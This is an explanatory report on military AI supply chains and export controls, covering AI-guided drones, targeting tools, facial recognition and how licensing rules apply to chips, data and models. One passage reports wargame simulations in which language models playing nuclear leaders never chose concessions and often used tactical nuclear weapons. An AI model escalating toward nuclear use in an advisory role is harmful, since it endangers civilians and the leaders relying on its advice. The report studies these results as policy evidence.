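# Monitoring military AI supply chains and controlling exports of destabilising applications

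## Military AI, its supply chain and the control of arms exports

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, sort intelligence, pick out targets and identify people. A *military AI application* is a weapon, targeting tool, surveillance system or other military system whose function depends on AI. Few countries build such a system entirely from their own parts. The computer may come from one state, the camera from another and the software from a third, and the state that assembles them may export the system. Governments have long regulated the arms trade by requiring exporters to get permission before sending weapons abroad. They now also have to regulate products whose most important part may be a file, or a small computer that anyone can buy.

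Governments worry about some of this trade for reasons beyond the harm a single weapon can do. An export is *destabilising* if it is likely to raise the risk of war, escalation, an arms race or the uncontrolled spread of weapons, though no treaty defines the term as it applies to AI.

### Three military AI applications

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that searches an area for a target and then dives into it. Russia uses one called the V2U on the Sumy front in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). That would make it an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps.

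People and software can share the choice of target. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, published by Tom's Hardware, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that operators launched the drone toward the station and on-board software then picked the aim point from the kinds of object it could recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone instead hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The account relies largely on Ukrainian officials and investigators, who are on one side of the war. Reporters did, however, photograph the computer modules in two similar wrecks, and Meduza's (2026) summary of the investigation notes that the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator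 could have guided them.

A targeting decision-support system filters information, forecasts events such as enemy troop movements, or recommends an action, and a person decides what to do. One example is Israel's Lavender, which its army has reportedly used to assist targeting in Gaza. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, the main difference between these systems and autonomous weapons is how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack immediately, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that this person may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends.

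Facial recognition software compares the features of a face across images to confirm who a person is or to find them in a crowd. *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how Israeli forces scan people at checkpoints in the West Bank and East Jerusalem before letting them pass. In Gaza, the army reportedly relies on technology from the Israeli company Corsight AI, whose products are also used by banks and shops. Such software is a *dual-use item*, meaning a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Facial recognition data can also be used in other military systems, and Bromley and Maletta report allegations that the army used it to train and operate one called Lavender.

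### What crosses a border at each layer

*Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as the physical and virtual resources that developers need to build and deploy AI models. For a military system, the chain also includes weapons makers and armed forces. It consists of the firms and states that provide the system's chips, sensors, data, software, models, assembly and updates.

Chips usually travel inside a larger product. The V2U and the Molniya both carry a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the US company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. In the V2U it sits on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), in the *Long War Journal*, lists it among several Western components that reached the drone despite sanctions and export controls. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, in *War&Sanctions*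 (2026), reported another in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, and said only that this may indicate the use of AI. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that buyers there can get it through resale markets. A chip in an ordinary commercial product may therefore cross several borders, and the first exporter may not know that it will end up in a weapon.

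Sensors move in much the same way. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the V2U has a light sensor from Sony of Japan and a Chinese-made rangefinder. Image sensors are also used in phones and cars, so a customs officer can learn little about their final use by inspecting a shipment.

Engineers teach software to recognise a tank by feeding it images labelled with their contents. These training data can cross a border on a drive or over a network, and may do so more than once if soldiers collect the images in one country and contractors label them in another. Weapons can also carry data that, unlike the chip, tie them to a particular place. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, and investigators recovered similar pictures from the Molniya modules, which had no encryption.

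Training produces a model, a file of numerical values that a computer uses to guess what an image contains. An exporter can keep the original and send a copy abroad, either as a download or installed on a computing module. A foreign army may license a model without building one. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard University, argues that building national models costs too much for smaller states, while Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use. Smaller states can therefore now license models they could not afford to build.

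Integration is the work of connecting a model to a camera, an autopilot and a warhead. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms developing standalone software for target recognition and the final approach, which can go into many different platforms. Integration work crosses borders as code, drawings and advice. The control lists that many governments share treat technical assistance connected with a controlled item as "technology", so an engineer can in principle export without shipping anything.

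Finished weapons are the easiest exports to recognise because they are physical objects, and governments have had military aircraft, missiles and bombs on their control lists for decades. But a licensing officer who sees only the shipment of a finished weapon misses the earlier trade that went into making it. UNITED24 Media reports that the V2U drone bears Russian markings although most of its parts are Chinese.

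After delivery, the supplier can still send or withhold new maps, new models or a longer list of recognisable targets. Tech Policy Press gives a precedent from before AI, in which France withheld source code for the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French authorisation to fit its own weapons to them. With a cloud service, the customer uses software that stays on the supplier's computers. Bromley and Maletta found that states disagree about whether the licence in such cases is needed for uploading the software, giving someone access to it or downloading it.

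The United States has addressed remote use by restricting hardware exports. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, set new restrictions on exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule covers the advanced chips that companies use to train large models and does not cover cheap modules inside drones.

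### Licences, sanctions and three agreements

An *export control* is a rule that a listed item, or an item for a listed use or user, may leave a country only with a licence. The exporter checks the national control list and, if the item is there, applies to a government office, stating the item, quantity, buyer, end user and intended use. Officials consider whether the buyer might misuse the item and whether there is a risk of *diversion*, in which an exported item passes to a user or use that the exporting state did not authorise. They may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and customs officers can stop a shipment that has no licence. A *catch-all control* extends the licence requirement to unlisted items because of their end use or end user. The lists keep changing. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing circuits to the EU's dual-use list,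 as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). States apply different tests to AI items.

A *sanction* is a restriction aimed at a particular state, firm or person to change its conduct or penalise it. Export controls traditionally apply to every recipient, and governments justify them by the need to stop weapons spreading and to protect security. SIPRI draws this distinction in a June 2026 briefing and adds that governments have increasingly blurred it. A month later, for example, China's commerce ministry put 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, on its export control list and barred the supply of Chinese dual-use items to them, citing national security and non-proliferation. Yet a ministry spokesperson also called the step a response to EU sanctions on 14 firms from mainland China and Hong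 Kong, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The measure was legally an export control but served the purpose of a sanction, so the law a government uses to refuse a licence is not enough to establish its motive without the facts of the case.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding group of 42 states that agrees lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control. It began work in 1996, succeeding a Cold War body that had restricted sales to communist countries. Its founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), gives the aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. The munitions list has 22 main entries, and the dual-use list includes electronics, computers and sensors. Members report arms transfers outside the group to one another every six months, but each state decides for itself whether to sell. According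 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the group has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. New list entries need consensus, and Russia, a member, has used its veto to block some. China is not a member; SIPRI reports that its application stalled over members' concerns about its past exports.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013 binds only the states that have joined it. It sets rules for authorising transfers of conventional arms and requires governments to refuse some exports and assess the risks of others. The ATT and the Wassenaar Arrangement cover some of the same ground, but their memberships differ, so a state can promise to control a list of goods and still have no treaty duty to refuse a particular sale. The Wassenaar members welcomed the treaty in June 2013 and offered to help other states carry it out, according to NTI, but this did not make any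 of them a party to it.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, deals mainly with how armed forces use weapons. It is part of *international humanitarian law* (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. Blanchard and Bruun call it the foremost international forum on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts, which meets under the convention and decides by consensus, has yet to produce binding rules on these weapons. The group has mostly not treated AI as an essential feature of an autonomous weapon, and some definitions include landmines. Its subject therefore includes weapons without AI but excludes military AI that is not itself an autonomous weapon, such as decision-support software and facial recognition.

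### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, state A makes a computing module, and a firm in state B trains a target-recognition model on labelled images. State C builds 500 loitering munitions with the module and the model and sells them to state D. Some then reach an armed group in state E.

A belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty. B belongs to both, and C belongs to neither. D is not under a UN embargo, so no Security Council embargo prohibits C from selling to it.

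Each government would see a different export. Officials in A would see a small computer, and officials in B would see a file, if the firm told them about it. Only C would export a recognisable weapon, and C has made neither Wassenaar's political commitments nor the ATT's legal ones. If C authorised the sale only for D's own forces and the munitions then reach E, that is diversion. By then, A and B may not know that the munitions contain their products.

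It is tempting to ask simply whether international law lets governments stop this. That runs four questions together, and the answers need not agree.

SIPRI's briefing recognises a right of states to decide the content of their national export controls, which apply to firms and goods within their reach. State A could require a licence for its module even if the Wassenaar members had never listed it.

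A state that can refuse a licence is not necessarily obliged to. SIPRI traces a general obligation to regulate trade in military and dual-use items to sources that include the Geneva Conventions and Security Council Resolution 1540. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, so it has little bearing on 500 conventional munitions. Unlike A and C, B also has duties under the ATT.

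A could monitor others by studying wreckage from E, buying trade records or asking C where the modules went, but it would need C's consent to send inspectors into C's factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 chip rule. This is an example of a government monitoring others for its own purposes, but it does not show that any government has a duty to do so.

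A could punish C by ending aid or refusing it further licences, even if C had broken no law. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act *retorsion*. A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Before taking one against C, A or B would have to identify an obligation that C had broken, but C never joined the two arrangements that deal most directly with its sale.

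## Deciding which military AI applications are destabilising

In the invented case, state C's licensing officials have to judge the export of 500 loitering munitions before the shipment leaves. At that point they know the product and the buyer, but not that an armed group will end up with the munitions. Calling the export destabilising is therefore a prediction, and the officials need an account of how the weapon would cause the harm, with evidence for each step.

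### How an application could lead to war

Targeting software can shorten the time between spotting a target and attacking it. The other side then has less time to find out whether an attack was deliberate or limited, so it may assume the worst and respond on a large scale, which prompts an even larger response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information can together produce this escalation without any machine deciding to start a war.

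The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives good evidence that AI can speed up a bombing campaign. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. They reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the US regional commander credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. This does not show that AI widened the war, since the two governments had ordered a large-scale attack from the start.

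A mistake made at speed could also set off an escalation. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to media reports cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. People under pressure make such mistakes without AI too. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

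Evidence on how AI might behave in a crisis comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, which fits the worry about lost time. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

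Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, although nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the crisis questions. The difference between answering a single question and playing a long contest that a model can lose may explain part of the gap between the two results.

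Neither experiment compared the models with people, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All these studies concern models that advise or replace leaders, so a licensing official can learn very little from them about a drone that recognises propane tanks.

Leaders might use force more readily if machines let them risk fewer soldiers or expect a quick win. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns but offers no evidence. The nearest thing to evidence from the Iran war is the opinion of Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, but he did not say that this confusion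 caused the war.

An autonomous weapon might also start a fight that no leader chose. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a weapon patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A well-documented weakness of AI models could cause such a mistake: they often perform worse in surroundings that differ from their training data. A model trained on images of forests, for example, may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

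Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. If AI helped an enemy find its missiles and submarines, a government might launch them early for fear of losing them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument and lists small AI-steered drones as another threat. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian airfields that house nuclear-capable bombers. The attack supports the claim that such forces are vulnerable, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that a government would launch early.

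Threats to warning and command systems are harder to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a weaker state might let a machine make its launch decision, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. It also grants that a machine might decide more rationally than people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but AI can still shape the information those humans receive. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report a documented US plan to link nuclear command and control to a wider military network in which AI helps to analyse incoming data. They argue that this would be dangerous, but the danger has not been established.

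The evidence is most visible for cheap mass attacks. If software does the pilot's work, an attacker can launch more drones than it has trained operators for. The defender may run out of interceptors, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. On 16 November 2026, Russia said that it had intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones, and Moscow's mayor said that about 600 had flown toward the capital's region, according to the Associated Press article *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). These figures come from one side, and the article does not include how many of the drones relied on AI. They show that a state can launch attacks on this scale nearly five years into a war, but not whether this ability would make a state more likely to start one.

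Software could also bring guided weapons to armed groups. A group unable to train a target-recognition model could copy one and install it on a commercial drone. The state it attacked might then retaliate against the group's host or sponsor. The General Assembly also names this risk as a concern. The Washington Institute's example from Yemen involves help for a government instead. US forces reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets among the Houthis, an armed group. Saudi Arabia could benefit from the tool's output without receiving the software, so sharing output this way may leave no export to inspect.

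### The Wassenaar questions

Officials know more about what military AI systems can do than about how other governments will react to them. Yet the only detailed guidance that Wassenaar members share on destabilising arms includes many questions about those reactions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations", as the head of its secretariat confirmed in August 2026 (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*). Members judge a state's build-up of arms against the other forces in the region, and the Arrangement's founding document sets no number at which a build-up becomes destabilising. Under the same document, transfers should not help to develop military capabilities that undermine stability, so members can consider more than the quantity of arms.

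Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted their guidance on judging arms accumulations in 1998 and amended it in 2004 and 2011. The guidance, which appears in the Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), is a list of non-binding questions in no fixed order of priority. C is not a member, but its officials could use the questions to assess the sale of 500 munitions to D.

The officials would ask whether D wants the munitions to defend itself, gain an advantage over a neighbour, win prestige or copy the design. They would also ask whether the munitions fit D's military doctrine and whether its promises about the end user are believable. An order larger than D's forces could plausibly need would suggest that D intends to pass some of the munitions on or take them apart. The officials would also look for a clear risk that D would use the munitions to seize territory, suppress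 human rights or violate the laws of war.

Numbers matter most in the questions about the region. Officials compare the size of each state's forces, its weapons in service and in store, their quality, the readiness of the troops, and whether their training and deployment suit attack or defence. They then consider whether neighbours would see the purchase as a threat, and whether the actual balance of forces would justify that view. They also consider whether neighbours would buy similar weapons, or feel in a crisis that they had to use force first. These questions apply well to AI weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what such weapons can do has already led several states to invest heavily, because policymakers would rather overestimate the weapons than fall behind.

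Officials also consider which arms control treaties D has joined and whether it keeps to them, any civil war or UN embargo, and whether D can afford the purchase. They ask whether the munitions would bring a new capability to the region, whether defences against them exist, and whether D has enough trained people to use them. A weapon that isn't destabilising by itself may become so in combination with other equipment. Officials also consider whether D could learn to build its own munitions, whether the weapons might endanger the forces of C or its allies, and how well D guards its stockpiles against theft and diversion to terrorists.

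The guidance does not explain how to weigh the answers. Suppose D has a sound defensive reason for its purchase, but its neighbour would respond by buying 1,000 munitions of its own. C's officials could then justify either granting or refusing a licence.

### What a count misses

Wassenaar members report arms transfers in eight categories, which include tanks, warships, missiles, small arms, and military aircraft and drones. There is no category for software. The 500 munitions would probably count as drones or missiles. The target-recognition model from state B would not be counted, although the munitions could not find their targets without it.

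Quantity is a poor measure of what software adds, because an army that receives one copy of a model can install it on every compatible drone it owns. An update could let 500 drones that need an operator work without one, and the regional count would stay at 500.

Counting components does not show which applications are destabilising. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI contains no distinct hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. In their view, the distinctive part is the data a system learns from. They also reject the amount of computing power used in training as a substitute criterion. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that does not account for narrow models built for a single military task.

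A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz use the case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that independent experts can check against an objective standard. Two drones with the same airframe and computer may behave quite differently, and an inspector who weighs or scans them will not learn why.

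The Wassenaar guidance includes questions about new capabilities and technology that a state acquires by "intangible means", as well as about quantities. These questions can apply to AI models as well as missiles. Officials can answer them only if they know what the software does and which weapons the buyer will connect to it.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI wrote in 2026 that existing treaties and export control groups give clear guidance on when to deny licences for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After years of discussion, there is still no equally specific agreement on which military and security uses of AI might warrant special restriction. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes changes to the control lists for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, but mentions no entry for AI.

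Brockmann suggests that states specify which end uses should trigger export controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and consider adding facial recognition systems to control lists. Existing legal texts do not identify which military AI applications are destabilising. The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to assess an export's effect on peace and security but does not single out AI, and the draft characterisation of autonomous weapons under the CCW describes a class of weapon regardless of its effect on stability.

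### Judging the technology or the user

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight of military systems that meet two criteria based on how the system behaves. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets or unpredictable escalation. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. A decision-support tool would qualify even if a person approved every strike. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar, would not qualify because it follows simple and predictable rules. A system can meet both criteria without making war more likely.

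Critics of such a test can point out that the same technology also protects people. The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force special operations said AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit during the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He credited this with making American crews safer. He was praising his own equipment, but faster warnings could plausibly protect crews, and a rule against fast targeting software could easily restrict those warnings too.

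The evidence on precision is weaker. The General Assembly accepts that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for that benefit in Somalia, where US forces introduced early Maven software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose. The number of strikes and the rules for them could have changed over the same period, so this does not establish that AI caused the rise. Even so, an exporter should not assume that AI will make strikes more precise.

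AI could also help keep the peace if it made defences so good that an attacker expected to fail. This claim is hard to test because deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens" (Freedman and Michaels, quoted in Fujimoto and Benz).

People who favour judging the user can cite the rules for armed drones as a precedent. In a 2016 statement, reproduced in CNAS's *Joint Declaration* (2016), a group of governments accepted that drones can support peace and security but warned that their misuse could fuel conflict. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, takes a similar view of AI. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results of an operation, not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

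But a careful user cannot remove every danger. The border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack could belong to a cautious and peaceful state. Judging the user also requires officials to predict a buyer's conduct for as long as the weapon works, through changes of government and new software. Relying on such a prediction is more reasonable if the supplier keeps the software on its own computers and can cut off access. Once the buyer has a copy that works without the supplier, the exporter has little control over its use, and officials should give more weight to what other users could do with the technology.

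### Three systems compared

The table applies three tests to the three kinds of system from the first section: a count of weapons, the test from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and a test of use and user.

| System | Count of weapons | Technology test | Use and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-guided loitering munition | Each munition adds one | Meets both criteria | Lower concern for defence against invasion; higher if the buyer claims a neighbour's land or leaks weapons |
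| Targeting decision-support tool | Adds nothing | Meets both criteria, even with human approval | Depends on how well staff check its advice and what they attack |
| Facial recognition software | Adds nothing | Meets the second criterion only if it helps to select targets for force | Lower concern at a bank; higher at a military checkpoint or in targeting |

Two competent assessors could still disagree about whether the loitering munition is destabilising. One would note that 500 of them could stop a larger neighbour's tanks and so discourage an invasion, and the other that they could destroy the neighbour's air defences in a surprise attack. Both would be right about what the weapon can do, so their disagreement would be about D's intentions and its neighbour's fears.

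For a decision-support tool, assessors are more likely to argue about evidence, and the count would not help them. One who was impressed by quicker warnings to aircrews might approve a sale to an ally with trained analysts. A colleague who had studied Minab might ask how many seconds those analysts would spend on each target, and refuse the sale if the buyer could not answer.

Whether facial recognition software counts as destabilising depends partly on what stability includes. Scanning faces at a checkpoint does not cause one state to invade another, so an assessor concerned only with war between states might leave the sale to a human rights review. But the Wassenaar guidance also covers internal stability and civil war. An assessor who gave weight to those criteria, or who feared that the buyer would use the faces to build a target list, could call the same software destabilising.

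## Deciding whether an AI export needs a licence

Officials can consider whether a sale is destabilising only if the exporter needs a licence. Exporters normally work this out themselves through *classification*, checking the product against the national control lists and then the sale against the rules on end uses and end users. They can ask the licensing office when they are unsure. Stability hardly matters at this stage. A replacement tank track needs a licence because it is a tank part, but a program that could upset a regional balance needs none if no list entry or end-use rule covers it.

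### The questions in order

An exporter, or an official checking its work, asks:

1. Does the munitions list describe the item?
2. If not, does the dual-use list describe it?
3. If the item is software, did its developer specially design or modify it for something on either list?
4. If the item is technology, meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, is it "required" for the performance that makes the product a controlled one?
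5. Is the software or technology exempt because it is in the public domain, on general retail sale or part of basic scientific research?
6. If the lists do not cover the item, does a catch-all control apply because of its use or user?

The munitions list mostly describes kinds of military equipment. The dual-use list mostly sets technical thresholds for properties such as a computer's speed or a camera's sensitivity, so a computer just below the threshold is unlisted even when an army buys it. Neither list has a general entry for AI models. A model usually needs a licence only because it is connected to a listed product.

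For software, the phrase "specially designed or modified" describes that connection. SIPRI gives the example of software that enables a specific function in a controlled item, and notes that some states apply the phrase more strictly than others. The Wassenaar lists do not define the phrase, but US regulations define it at length. The US definition first covers software made for use in or with a controlled item, then excludes some of it, for example if records from the time of development show that the developer also meant it for uncontrolled products. Two firms with nearly identical programs could therefore get different answers if only one kept such records.

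"Required" is a narrower test, covering only the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function. A textbook on neural networks may help an engineer build a guided munition, but it fails the test because it also helps with thousands of other products.

A trained model could count as either technical data or software. It is a file of numbers, which resembles technical data, but a developer can also package it with the program that runs it and sell the result as software. The Wassenaar definition of technical data lists "models" as an example, alongside blueprints and formulae, and SIPRI thinks this could conceivably include AI models. However, the word is weak support for that reading. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the same word in the US regulations back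 to at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

Software or technology is in the public domain if anyone may pass it on without restriction, and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, with no practical aim. Governments can read these exemptions narrowly. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published research on bird flu in an American journal. A court agreed in 2013 that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic research, although an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. An AI researcher who publishes a method for recognising armoured vehicles could face the same argument.

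The last check is whether a catch-all control applies. In the common international form that SIPRI describes, these controls cover unlisted items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. National rules differ on whether exporters must act on their own knowledge or only after the government informs them, and on which countries and users are covered.

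### Software and technology on the munitions list

The last two entries on the munitions list, ML21 and ML22, cover software and technology. If a military AI model needs a licence, it will most likely be under one of these entries.

ML21 covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment. It also lists some specific kinds of software, including programs specially designed for military command and intelligence. ML21 would probably cover a decision-support tool that a contractor built for an army, but it might not cover a commercial data platform that the army bought unmodified, even if its analysts used the platform for the same work.

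ML21 also covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. This matters a great deal for cheap drones, because a program that turns a crop-spraying drone into a guided weapon can need a licence even though the drone does not.

ML22 covers technology required for developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing items on the munitions list, even if that technology could also be used in a civilian product. It excludes public-domain information, basic research and the minimum a customer needs to operate an item whose export the government has already approved. An exporter can therefore send an operating manual with a licensed munition, but not the drawings for building another one.

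### The invented case, item by item

A and B are Wassenaar members, so their national lists should follow the common ones. C may have copied those lists or written its own. Suppose it copied them.

The basic learning algorithm is the easiest item to rule out as needing a licence. Developers use the same few families of algorithm for medical scans, translation and weapons, and usually publish them. SIPRI concludes that in most cases such an algorithm would fail the "required" test, even if the finished model needed a licence.

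It is harder to decide whether the labelled images need a licence. Aerial photographs have no obvious military purpose, but each step in selecting, cropping and labelling them gives evidence of what people want the model to do. Labels such as "car" and "lorry" would suit a traffic survey, while labels that separate one type of air-defence launcher from another in thermal images taken from above suggest a weapon. One official could argue that such images are required for the munition because it could not find its targets without them. Another could answer that the images only train the model, which guides the munition. The list does not settle the dispute, since it describes munitions by type and sets no performance level for recognising targets.

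Whether the model needs a licence depends more on how B's firm came to make it than on the file itself. If C commissioned it for this munition, the firm specially designed it for a listed weapon and needs a licence under ML21. If the firm sells a general vehicle detector to road agencies, border guards and C alike, the need for a licence depends on how B interprets "specially designed" and whether the firm modified the product for C. SIPRI notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or pay someone to create a proprietary data set. A custom data set helps licensing officers because it makes the intended use easier to prove.

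A's computing module resembles the small commercial computers found in the Russian drones. If its performance is below the dual-use thresholds, it is unlisted. The common form of the catch-all does not cover it either, because neither C nor D is under a UN embargo. Unless A's own law went further, its officials could not require a licence even if they knew the module was going into a loitering munition.

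The finished munition is clearly on the munitions list.

| Item | Does it need a licence? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | No | Very little |
| Labelled images | Uncertain | How specific the labels are, and how the state reads "required" |
| Trained model | Yes if made for the munition | A general design, or publication without restrictions |
| Computing module | Not under the lists | A national catch-all that is wider than the common one |
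| Finished munition | Yes | C's own list, if it differs from Wassenaar's |

Whether an AI export needs a licence is clear only at the two ends of the supply chain. Between them, two Wassenaar members could apply the same control wording to the same model and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

### Unlisted items under four legal systems

States may also control items that are not on the common lists, and their laws differ most on items like A's module. The main laws are the US Export Administration Regulations; the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation; the UK's Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use regulation the UK inherited from the EU; and China's 2020 Export Control Law and 2024 regulations on dual-use items.

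| | Unlisted items | Military end uses | Products made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Officials can tell a named firm that a particular export needs a licence | Wide for Russia, Belarus and foreign military intelligence; narrower for China's other military users | Covers many products made with US technology or containing US parts |
| EU | Catch-alls for certain uses, plus national measures for public security or human rights | The destination must be under an arms embargo | No general rule |
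| United Kingdom | Catch-alls for certain uses | Can cover armed forces, police and security services in embargoed countries and China | No general rule |
| China | Anything that may endanger national security or interests | Falls within the same wide test | Can cover products containing specified Chinese items or made with Chinese technology |

The United States has the most developed tools. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a firm an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive US items without a licence. These restrictions had automatically applied to companies owned by organisations on the list, but BIS (2025) suspended that provision until 10 November 2026.

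US law also covers some items outside the country. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, BIS can require a licence for an item made entirely abroad if the maker used certain US technology or equipment. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain US parts, but for most destinations it exempts a product if controlled US content makes up no more than a quarter of its value. A cheap unlisted module would usually be exempt once C had installed it in an expensive munition. A part on the US munitions list would still be controlled, because the State Department's rules have no such minimum.

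The EU regulation lets a member state require a licence for unlisted items that will be used in military equipment or to make it, but only if the buyer's country is under a UN, EU or similar arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Another provision covers unlisted products only if they are specially designed for covert surveillance and may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or IHL. An exporter of facial recognition software for an open checkpoint could therefore argue that the provision does not cover its product. Member states can also add their own controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines.

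Britain widened its inherited military end-use control in 2022 and added China to the countries covered. The government can now require a licence for most unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, whether or not the items will become part of a weapon. The wider control applies only once officials have informed the exporter. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) set out updated control-list entries for advanced computing and chipmaking equipment, which the department expected to take effect in early December 2026.

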